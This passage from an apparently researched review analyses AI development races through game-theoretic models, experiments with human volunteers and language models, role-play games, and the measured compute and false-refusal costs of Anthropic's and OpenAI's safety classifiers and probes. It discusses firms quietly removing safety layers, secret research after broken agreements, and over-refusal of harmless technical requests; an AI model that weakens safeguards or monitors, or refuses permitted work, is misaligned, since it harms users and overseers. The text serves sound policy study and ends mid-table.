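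Liability makes a firm pay for harm it causes to others. Suppose an accident does 2,000 of damage, mostly to bystanders, and the firm pays only 200 of it. If courts made it pay more than 750, which is still less than the full damage, it would keep the layer even against a rival that had removed its own. However, a firm worth 500 can't lose more than 500, so larger claims would not change its decision. Compulsory insurance could solve this, but only if the insurer can see whether the layer is there and charges more when it is missing.

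Removing a layer gives a firm less of an advantage if customers value safety. In the example, the extra accidents cost the firm 8, so removal is no longer profitable if its advantage falls from 30 points to below 8. Customers are unlikely to react that strongly to the removal of a layer they can't see, such as a chatbot's output filter.

Developers also have less reason to skip safety work that improves the product. If testing for dangerous failures also uncovers ordinary faults that would drive customers away, skipping the tests saves time but loses sales. A firm under pressure would then keep the safety layers that help sell the product and drop those that protect only third parties. An outsider who saw only the visible layers could think that competition had done no harm.

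### The race to build the first AI

In the two-firm example, each firm either keeps or removes one layer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models safety as a sliding scale. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so each unit of safety a team adds reduces its progress by an equal amount. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

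A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the hostility between teams and runs from 0 to 1. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it regards a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

The case where every team knows every other team's capability is the easiest to work out, because only the top two matter. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s × (1 − e). It therefore holds back as long as:

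s × (1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible while still winning. If its lead Δ is smaller than the hostility e, it chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, and the probability of disaster is 1 − Δ / e. If its lead is at least e, it chooses complete safety. For example, with a lead of 0.3 and a hostility of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the hostility raises the safety level to 0.6 and cuts the chance of disaster to 40%.

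More teams increase the danger because they make close races more likely. The leader's average advantage is µ / (n + 1), where n is the number of teams. With µ at 3, it falls from 1 with two teams to 0.5 with five. The formulas that Armstrong and his co-authors derived give these chances of disaster when µ is 3 and hostility is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 40% |
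| Only its own capability | 15% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 30% | 54% |

Knowing more about capability also makes the race more dangerous. Suppose two teams know nothing about anyone's capability and both start from complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises by a third of a point. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra point of risk, so the cut isn't worth making. With five teams, each expects to win only a fifth of the time, so the extra risk matters less and each cuts its safety to 60%.

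A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, but weak teams rarely win. When every team's capability is public, even a strong team cuts its precautions if a rival is close behind.

Public information and extra teams do not always raise the risk. Armstrong and colleagues found that public information can be safer than private information when hostility is low and capability matters little. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. If µ is 5 and hostility is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3% with two teams and about 1.3% with five, because the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

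Several assumptions make this race so dangerous. In the model, taking more precautions always slows a team down, and the team that comes second earns no commercial reward. At the highest level of hostility, a team loses no more by causing a disaster than by coming second, whereas an accident in the two-firm example costs twice the value of the market.

The winning rule is also abrupt, so when capabilities are public, a tiny cut in safety can turn certain defeat into certain victory. The online post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* starts from another simple race, in which two players with equal resources divide them between safety and capability. It argues that the collapse in safety results from unrealistic assumptions. If a little extra speed only slightly raises the chance of winning, a firm stops cutting safety when the next cut would add more danger than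 advantage.

### The number of competitors

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

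They also found a critical number of firms above which firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. To see how this can be rational, suppose, with invented numbers, that AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe worth −200 to every firm, no matter who builds it first, and that otherwise the winner gains 100. Winning is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20 on average, but if a rival will build AGI anyway, losing is worth −80. Each firm would therefore rather win than lose, although all would be better off if nobody raced.

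UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, suggests this could explain why some AI executives call for regulation while investing billions in development. A rule that binds every firm frees each one from having to keep pace with the others. Executives might also behave this way if they were insincere or expected regulation to hurt smaller rivals more, so their behaviour is not strong evidence for the model.

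Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on safety also depends on the critical number. Below that number of firms, they make AGI safer because firms spend some of the extra money on safety, while above it they make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore increase the risk in an industry with few firms and reduce it in one with many.

Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached a nearly opposite conclusion about the number of firms. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models players who compete by pushing an unsafe activity further without knowing the level at which it would destroy them all. Two competitors are enough to create the danger, and adding more makes the players less reckless. The most reckless player alone determines which levels of activity can be an equilibrium. In this model the danger comes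 from crossing an unknown threshold, whereas in the 2026 model it comes from spending too little on safety. Whether more competitors make AI more or less dangerous therefore depends on how the danger arises.

### Rules that spread by imitation

Real managers may not work out an equilibrium. In evolutionary models, players follow simple rules and copy the ones that earn more, so those rules spread. The Anh Han and colleagues have built such models of AI races since 2020. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) uses a recent one to interpret the choices of volunteers in an experimental race.

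In the model, two players choose between safe and unsafe development each round, for at least five rounds. A safe choice moves a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moves it one and a half steps and brings a larger immediate reward, but raises the chance of a setback if the player wins or ties. The model includes four strategies. One always plays safe, and another always plays unsafe. The other two respond to the rival's previous move, one starting safe and the other unsafe.

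The most successful rule depends on the largest setback risk a player can build up. At a maximum of 10%, always playing unsafe does best. At 60%, the best rule starts unsafe and then responds to the rival, and at 90% it starts safe and then responds. These results hold when players reliably copy successful rules. Fernández Domingos and Han matched the volunteers' choices better with a version in which players copied less reliably and switched rules at random more often, which produces a more even mixture of rules.

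In this game the setback affects only the player who took the risks, much as liability would, and a large enough private risk again makes caution the better strategy. The result at 60% shows that even players who would respond to a cautious rival may do best by opening aggressively. The two-firm example can't show this because its firms choose only once.

Researchers also use evolutionary models to study regulation, which can backfire if speed benefits everyone and the safety layer prevents little harm. In the two-firm example, if both firms remove the layer and the technology arrives so much sooner that the market is worth 120 instead of 100, each firm gets 0.50 × 120 − 0.05 × 200 = 50, compared with 48 if both keep it. A rule requiring the layer would then leave each firm 2 worse off.

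The rule could still be justified if accidents hurt other people. Removing both layers adds eight percentage points of accident risk across the two firms. If each accident causes bystanders a loss of more than 50, their expected loss exceeds the firms' combined gain of 4. Customers may also benefit from the faster product, in which case the loss per accident would have to be larger to justify the rule. A regulator needs to know who gains from speed and who is harmed by accidents, as with the lenient vehicle inspections in New York and Chile.

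### Accidents that hurt every firm

One firm's accident can damage a whole industry, for example by frightening customers or prompting a ban. In the two-firm example, this shared damage doesn't make either firm more careful. Suppose any accident costs both firms 200, whoever causes it. Each firm gets 46 if both keep the layer and 30 if both remove it, so each now loses 16 when both remove it, instead of 8. But a firm still earns 22 more by removing its own layer, because its own accidents already cost it 200 and it ignores what they cost its rival.

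Tan's *The Suicide Region* applies similar reasoning to countries racing for AGI. A catastrophe that ruins both sides equally does not affect the comparison between moving first and moving second, so even a terrible shared risk may not slow anyone down. A smaller disaster that served as a warning would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything. In Tan's model, a loss changes a player's decision only if it falls specifically on the player who takes the risk.

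The risk of shared harm can still lead firms to hold back if they watch each other and respond over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop AI. Safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed, g, which is a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more advanced firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

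The outcome depends on the effective hazard, λ, which is the constant rate of disaster that would make racing as costly as the changing risk actually does:

- If λ is below (1 − g) × (α − β), both firms race, and firms that are level with safety and each other cannot sustain permanent restraint.
- If λ is between that value and (1 − g) × α, both racing and restraint are equilibria.
- If λ is above (1 − g) × α, restraint is an equilibrium and universal racing is not.

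For example, if α is 2, β is 1 and safety advances at half the firms' top speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The lower cutoff is the extra growth in profit that the two firms get by racing together instead of keeping pace with safety. The upper cutoff is the growth that a leading firm gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. The range between them, where both outcomes are possible, depends on β, the damage that a rival's progress does to a firm's profits, and would disappear if β were zero.

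Within that range, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ at 0.9, in which one firm is slightly ahead. If the leader slows down and its rival does the same after catching up, both end up safe and better off than if they had raced. But if the rival is going to race regardless, the leader earns 1.5% less by pausing than by continuing at full speed, so a leader that expects this will race too.

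Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If safety advances at 90% of the firms' top speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2. The effective hazard can also fall, because racing firms don't get as far ahead of safety. A lower hazard weakens the reason for restraint, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model this never outweighs the lower cutoffs. Restraint also becomes easier if disaster is more likely or firms care more about the future.

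Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain. Developers often have internal models more advanced than any they have released. If a rival learns about progress only when a product comes out, a firm that breaks an understanding can build a larger lead before anyone responds. In the middle range, restraint works only if this delay in detection is short enough. With the profit figures above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, the model's formula implies that firms can tolerate a delay about seven times longer when the hazard is 0.9 than when it is 0.6.

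In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, information about rivals increases danger because teams choose a safety level only once, and a team that learns a rival is close has reason to cut safety further. Such information can reduce danger in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that see a rival's progress can change course to punish cheating. Frontier developers release AI systems repeatedly, so their situation is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, unless one of them expects a decisive breakthrough that would leave the others no time to respond.

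In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at the same speed whatever the firms do, and firms choose only how fast to develop. The model therefore applies more directly to launching a product before its safeguards are ready than to removing existing safeguards. It also counts only lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms cared about harm to society.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

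A developer in a race has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would choose. Speed may win it the prize, and its rivals bear part of the danger it creates. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much each reason contributes to this extra speed.

In Gan's model, three developers go from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and the rest serves customers. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a developer that takes longer usually reaches the dangerous later stages better prepared. Gan assumes that when half of the computing power goes to capability research, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from a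 worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

A developer accepts another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger. In a race among N developers, the required reduction in cumulative hazard is:

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 8.3%

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. Under a single rule for the whole industry, a reduction of only 0.25% would justify the delay. Of the difference, 0.5 percentage points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds, and 7.5 arise because the developers are competing for the prize.

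Gan then removes each reason in turn to see how the race changes. The length in the third row follows from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed no longer helps to win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Each developer counts all the danger it adds, but still competes for the prize | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
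| One rule for all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, which is 91% of the gap between the race and the common rule. If developers first count all the danger they add, removing the contest then closes only 39% of the gap. The order matters because the two causes of the gap multiply each other. A developer that counts a third of the danger behaves as if every benefit of speed were three times as large. Averaging the two orders attributes 65% of the gap to the contest. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%.

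These percentages rest on an assumption about how fast developers would race, not on measurements of the AI industry. Gan chose the value of κ that produced the assumed speed, so the contest accounts for whatever part of that speed the other forces do not. If κ were half as large, developers would spend 8% of their computing power on capability research and the risk would be 49%. If it were twice as large, they would spend 95% and the risk would be 81%.

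The method also fails when the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%. No value of κ then reproduces the assumed speed, because developers would exceed that speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the model should use a higher figure because those estimates don't assume a full-speed race.

The model also suggests that developers would offset some of the benefit of better safeguards, such as an added safety layer, by going faster. When Gan raises safety research from 5% to 25% of every developer's computing power, the developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, but it would fall to about 4% if a common rule also set the pace.

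A cautious developer can do little alone. If it adopts the common rule's pace, its two rivals slow down only from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about such commitments, because in their model rivals respond to a credible promise by becoming more careful. In Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize. When the prize is small compared with what every surviving developer keeps, a modest slowdown by one developer makes its rivals speed up.

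Publishing every capability finding immediately would remove both reasons to race. No developer could get ahead, and each would take account of all the danger its research added, because that research would advance the whole industry. Gan treats this as an ideal case. In practice, developers publish late and keep some research private, and foreign competitors can read what they publish.

### The White House accord

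Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump published on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Basu (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*) summed up the terms for the companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is voluntary, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it legally binding.

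The accord asks each company for four layers of protection. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how they behave, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. An internal team makes sure those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator provides an independent check, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. If the auditor and the committee rely on the internal team's measurements, an error by that team could make all three layers fail together, which is called a common-cause failure.

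In Gan's model, the accord does not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed and leaves each developer's reward for going faster unchanged. Making the four layers compulsory would not slow the race either. The layers could still reduce the danger by increasing safety work or making it more effective, but developers would offset part of the gain by speeding up.

Gan's model does not show whether competitive pressure would lead the companies to remove these layers, because it fixes the amount of safety work and lets developers choose only their speed. The two-firm example is more relevant. The accord has no penalties, so a company that quietly weakened its controls would face consequences only from customers, courts or rivals, and it would not have to publish the audit results that might reveal the change.

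## Experiments in which people play a race

The race models predict what players would do if they maximised their earnings or copied whoever earned most. Experiments record what people do under similar incentives. In July 2026 Fernández Domingos and Han reported the experiment closest to AI development, an online game in which pairs of volunteers played rival technology companies.

### The rules of the 2026 race

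The volunteers played the game on which the evolutionary model is based. A Safe choice moved a player forward one step, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. In each round, the two players chose without knowing each other's choice, and Unsafe earned 1.4 points more than Safe whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average and nobody knew which would be the last. The player who had moved furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

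Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the condition. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds in the 60% condition had a 30% chance of losing everything.

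Of the 471 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, 340 finished the experiment. The main regressions cover 2,888 decisions made by 338 participants from the second round onward.

### Little response to the level of risk

The data supported neither of the two main hypotheses that Fernández Domingos and Han registered before collecting it. They had expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They had also expected a person's appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play.

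The table compares the volunteers with the evolutionary model in which players reliably copy successful rules. The model's predictions appear in a follow-up study, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026). The earnings are averages for two players who make the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Earnings each, both always Safe | Earnings each, both always Unsafe | Unsafe choices, model | Unsafe choices, volunteers |
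|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £1.18 | £1.22 | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | £1.18 | £0.54 | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | £1.18 | £0.14 | 2% | 56% |

At 60%, the game resembles the earlier example of two firms with one safety layer. Both players would earn more if both stayed safe, yet the model predicts almost constant Unsafe play. The volunteers played Unsafe less often than predicted at 60%, but far more often than predicted at 90%. Their behaviour did not change at all where the model predicts the sharpest change.

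The higher rate in the 10% condition is hard to interpret. Fernández Domingos and Han added that condition after seeing the first results and ran it months later. About 69% of its participants were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% condition and 43% in the 90% condition. The difference in rates was statistically significant in a simple comparison but not in the main regressions.

Pham and colleagues found that individual rates covered nearly the whole possible range. The average of 56% therefore combines very cautious players with very reckless ones, and does not imply that people were choosing almost at random.

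### Responses to the rival and to falling behind

The headline findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers carried out after their planned tests had found nothing. The clearest finding is that, among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would turn a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe into a chance of about 65%.

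This pattern fits the strategies in the evolutionary model that copy a rival's previous move. It also fits Fudenberg and Koh's argument that restraint depends on what each firm sees the other doing. However, the rival's move may be a response to the player's earlier choices. If a player keeps choosing Unsafe and provokes the rival into doing the same, the player's next Unsafe choice looks like imitation in the data. In a regression of the type Fernández Domingos and Han had originally planned, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

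The evidence on race position is weaker than the study's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development*, suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of an Unsafe choice by 26% in one full regression (p = 0.048) and by 21% in the other (p = 0.113). The two regressions differ only in whether they account for the player's first move. When the player had just chosen Unsafe, a larger lead was instead estimated to raise the odds of another Unsafe choice. In simpler regressions that averaged over these situations, players who were ahead also chose Unsafe slightly more often, but the difference was not significant.

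Even a reliable effect of position would not show that players feared falling behind. Only winners and tied players could suffer a setback, so a player who expected to lose could collect the extra 1.4 points each round at no risk. Unlike these players, a real developer that is behind its rivals can still cause an accident.

### The missing comparison group

Every participant was in a race, so the experiment cannot show what competition itself adds. The three conditions varied the risk but not the rivalry, a limitation that Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge. Some people would probably have chosen Unsafe with no rival, for the extra points or the excitement. The researchers' suggestion that policy should focus on reducing competitive pressure may be right, but the experiment did not test the effect of doing so.

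The players also risked only their own earnings, while an AI accident can harm people outside the company. The players were individuals making quick decisions for a couple of pounds. A firm has safety staff, lawyers and a reputation, which might make it more careful, but it also has investors and far more to win.

An earlier experiment on scientific competition did include a group without rivals. Tiokhin and Derex (2019), in *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, had 260 students guess whether most of the 25 hidden tiles in a grid were yellow or blue. Students could uncover as many tiles as they liked before guessing, but each one took time. The group without rivals earned 15 cents for every correct guess and lost 15 cents for every wrong one. The other group had the same payments, except that students earned nothing on a grid if their rival, a previous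 participant whose game had been recorded, had guessed it correctly in less time.

Competition led students to uncover 3.7 fewer tiles per grid, and their accuracy fell by 7 percentage points. In another version, students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile, so they could also beat the rival by working faster. They again uncovered about three fewer tiles per grid, but showed no sign of working faster.

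This is the best experimental evidence here that competition can cause people to do less checking. Structural biologists likewise told Hill and Stein that they would plan fewer checks if they expected a rival. A simple model of the game also predicts less checking, because the best strategy against a careful rival is to guess just before they do. The rules may have exaggerated the effect, because students who were beaten to a correct answer escaped the penalty for a wrong guess, which made carelessness less risky. The rules may also have understated it, because the recorded rival could not speed up in response, so the two sides could not drive each other to guess ever earlier.

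Competition does not always make people take more risk. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to play a card game with or without competition and found no overall difference in risk-taking. A sample that small could easily miss a modest effect.

### Tournaments and patent races

Other experiments varied how competitive a contest was. In *No Guts, No Glory*, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2017) designed tournaments in which the best strategy was always to take no risk. In the most competitive one, fewer than 10% of participants played that way in the first rounds, and most of the others took more risk as the game went on. People took less risk when there were fewer contestants. In a working paper, Eriksen and Kvaløy (2015) suggested that people may associate success with risk-taking because bold winners come to mind easily. The race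 models explain why a firm might profit from removing a safety layer, but they leave out this kind of mistake, which might lead firms to remove one even when doing so loses them money.

Spadoni and Potters (2018), in *The effect of competition on risk taking in contests*, compared groups of two and eight players. In some contests a better performance only improved the chance of winning, and in others the best performance always won. Players were especially likely to take risks when the group was large and the best performance always won. This result agrees with the model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which more teams usually increase the danger and the slightest lead decides the race. It fits less well with Polborn's 2025 model, in which more competitors make players less reckless.

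Experiments have produced conflicting results on how players behave when they are behind, partly because they measure different things. Eriksen and Kvaløy (2012) found that trailing players in a tournament took significantly more risk than the leaders, and took more the further behind they were. In the patent-race experiment in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, players invested most in research when level with their rival, less when ahead and least when behind.

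Economic theory is consistent with both findings. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a firm that is behind competes hard if it has a chance to overtake, but should drop out if the leader can guarantee its lead. In the 2026 race, a trailing player could gain half a step on a Safe rival each round, so catching up usually looked possible. An AI developer with no chance of catching up might quit the race instead of cutting its safeguards.

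### A design that would isolate competition

A better experiment could keep most of the 2026 rules and randomly assign each person to one of three conditions:

- **No race.** The player develops alone and receives the prize at the end, however slowly they move.
- **A target.** The player wins the prize by moving further than a marker, which follows the recorded moves of a real earlier player.
- **A rival.** The player faces the same recorded moves, but the instructions truthfully describe them as another person's.

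Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of rewarding speed. Comparing the last two would show whether having a rival matters when the money at stake is the same.

The solo condition would also show how much Unsafe play comes from confusion or a taste for gambling. Suppose a solo player earns 1 point for each Safe round and 2.4 for each Unsafe one, and the maximum risk is 60%. Over nine rounds, always choosing Safe earns 109 points, while always choosing Unsafe earns an average of (100 + 9 × 2.4) × 0.4 ≈ 49. Anyone who often chose Unsafe would be acting against their financial interest, and researchers could subtract the solo rate of Unsafe play from the rate in the other conditions.

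Another advantage of recorded rivals is that they cannot react to the player. If researchers randomly chose recordings with many or few Unsafe moves, they could test whether a rival's behaviour causes imitation. In a further condition, a setback could take money from a bystander instead of the player, closer to the harm that an AI system does to outsiders.

The study would need only 140 people in each condition to have about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 8 percentage points in the rate of Unsafe play. This assumes that individual rates have a standard deviation of about 24 points, as the published results of the 2026 race imply. Recruiting people who make release decisions at technology companies would be much harder, but would give better evidence about firms.

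### Language models as players

Pham and colleagues had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the 2026 race, and compared their first five rounds with those of the human volunteers. The models' average rates of Unsafe play ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Most models also behaved much more uniformly than people. GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, at 54%, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's.

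Claude Opus 5 responded to risk much more sharply than the volunteers. It chose Unsafe almost every time at a maximum risk of 10% and almost never at 90%, as the evolutionary model predicts. But its overall rate of 33% implies that it also mostly chose Safe at 60%, where the evolutionary model predicts Unsafe. Each language model played against a copy of itself, which may have made it easier for both sides to settle on Safe.

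These results are poor evidence about how AI companies behave. Telling a model that its company's executive was more or less willing to take risks changed its rate of Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's own appetite for risk had almost no relation to their choices. Some models may also fail to keep track of the game. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and much smaller model, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but updated the state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. Pham and colleagues did not report this test for the seven models in the main comparison.

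Dave, Truong and colleagues' *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes a richer simulation, in which language models act as the strategy teams of six AI companies and divide each company's budget among research, safety and product development. The simulation tests how benchmark design affects the market, and all of its companies have rivals. Researchers could look for an effect of competition on the safety budget by running a version with only one company, although the result would still depend on how the language models portray executives' behavior.

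### Role-playing AI companies

People with more relevant experience have played AI developers in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about companies and governments racing to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games held between 2020 and 2024. At least 39 included people who worked, or were training to work, in AI development or governance, and AI companies arranged four for their own staff.

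Players running companies typically stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority in their own plans. As they approached the most advanced AI, some ignored safety until the very end, and others tried to persuade governments to pay for it. Agreements to slow down or develop the technology together were rare, and players often broke them, sometimes by continuing their research in secret. The broken agreements resemble the two-firm example, in which each firm gains by breaking an agreement, and the secret research is consistent with Fudenberg and Koh's result that secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain.

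The account relies on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game, and they completed written reports for only 17 of the 43 sessions. They also designed it so that companies would race ahead unless governments intervened. The games are therefore better evidence of how players justify and conceal cuts to safety once they are racing than of whether competition causes those cuts.

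## Measurements of what safeguards cost in language models

In the experimental race, the rules fixed how much a player gave up by choosing Safe. Real safeguards on language models use computing power, slow responses, block some harmless requests and make the models worse at some tasks. Developers have published figures for several of these effects, which give a rough idea of how much a firm could gain by removing a layer. They measured most of them on their own products, and they have a reason to show that the drawbacks of their safeguards are small.

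### Filters on inputs and outputs

The best-documented example is a pair of filters that Anthropic built to stop its Claude models from helping people make weapons of mass destruction, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025). One filter checks inputs and the other checks outputs. Each is a language model smaller than the one it guards. To train the filters, Anthropic writes a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, called a constitution, and has another model generate examples of both.

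After each token (a word or part of a word) that the main model generates, the output filter estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. If the filter checked only complete answers, users would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it.

The two filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a sample of 5,000 real conversations, they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. That version covered only chemical weapons. With broader rules that also covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the same method wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic. An earlier prototype, which prioritized blocking attacks over everything else, refused about 44%.

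Sharma and colleagues first capped the false alarms they would accept on several sets of test requests, then set the thresholds to block as many attacks as they could within those caps. The false-refusal rate therefore partly reflects their judgment of how much annoyance users would tolerate.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that in some launches the company devoted up to 16% of its total computing to "safety reasoning", in which a model works through a written policy before judging a piece of content. Anthropic's first filters took a similar share, 19% on the same measure. However, the 16% is a maximum, and OpenAI uses this method on images and video as well as text. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that such reasoning can take a lot of time and computing. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces this burden by using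 small, fast filters to select the relevant content, so that the slower model checks only that.

### How the computing cost fell

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next filter, which used a similar approach. Anthropic began with a filter that reads each answer together with the request that prompted it. This was more reliable than the original pair but needed 50% more computing, so Anthropic looked for ways to use it less often.

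Suppose this full filter uses 3 units of compute per exchange and a lighter one uses 1. If the lighter filter checks every exchange and the full filter checks only the 10% that the lighter one flags, the average is 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units per exchange instead of 3. The lighter filter can be oversensitive because a false alarm leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

Anthropic then replaced the lighter filter with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate filter. The probe adds almost no computation and flagged about 5.5% of traffic, so the average computation for filtering falls to 0.055 × 3 ≈ 0.17 units. This is about an eighth of the earlier 1.3,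 which matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report for this step.

The finished system needs 3.5% of the compute that the original pair did. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that it adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, down from 23.7%. The system also held up better than its predecessors when people tried to break it, so Anthropic did not save compute by weakening protection. Google has been developing probes too. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites several studies in which a probe backed by a language model kept most of the language model's accuracy while using little more compute than the probe alone.

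A filter's overhead also depends on how much the model costs to run. If a filter adds 1% to the cost of running an expensive model, the same filter could add about 5% for a model that costs a fifth as much to run. Makers of cheap models therefore have more to gain by leaving it out.

The improvement in false refusals is smaller when the new system is compared with Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the original pair. That version refused 0.073% of traffic and the new system refuses 0.05%, about a third less, whereas Anthropic describes an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% over a month of real traffic. Some of the flagged requests may have been harmful, so the rate of wrongful refusals could be lower still.

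### The cost of a million requests

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If requests average 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the average request costs $0.008 + $0.02 = $0.028, and a million requests cost $28,000.

An overhead of 23.7% would add $6,636 to that bill, and one of 1% would add $280. Both figures are probably too high, because the price covers more than computing, and Anthropic measured the overheads on earlier models. Even so, the incentive to go without filters has shrunk. A rival that used none could have charged about 19% less for the same model and earned the same margin when the original filters were in use, but could charge only about 1% less with the new ones.

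Refusals now probably cost the developer more than the filter's computing does. The new system would refuse about 500 of the million requests and use $280 of computing, so refusals are the larger expense if each one loses the developer more than 56 cents in business. For the original pair, with 730 refusals and $6,636 of computing, the break-even point was about $9 per refusal.

### Harmless questions about dangerous subjects

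The average rate of false refusals across all users understates how often safeguards wrongly refuse people whose work is close to a forbidden subject. Sharma and colleagues report that their filters increased false refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than in ordinary traffic.

In an outside measurement, *BioFirewall* (2026) tested how three Claude models responded when asked to screen biological sequences, some of them toxins and some harmless.

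| Model | Toxin sequences refused | Harmless sequences refused |
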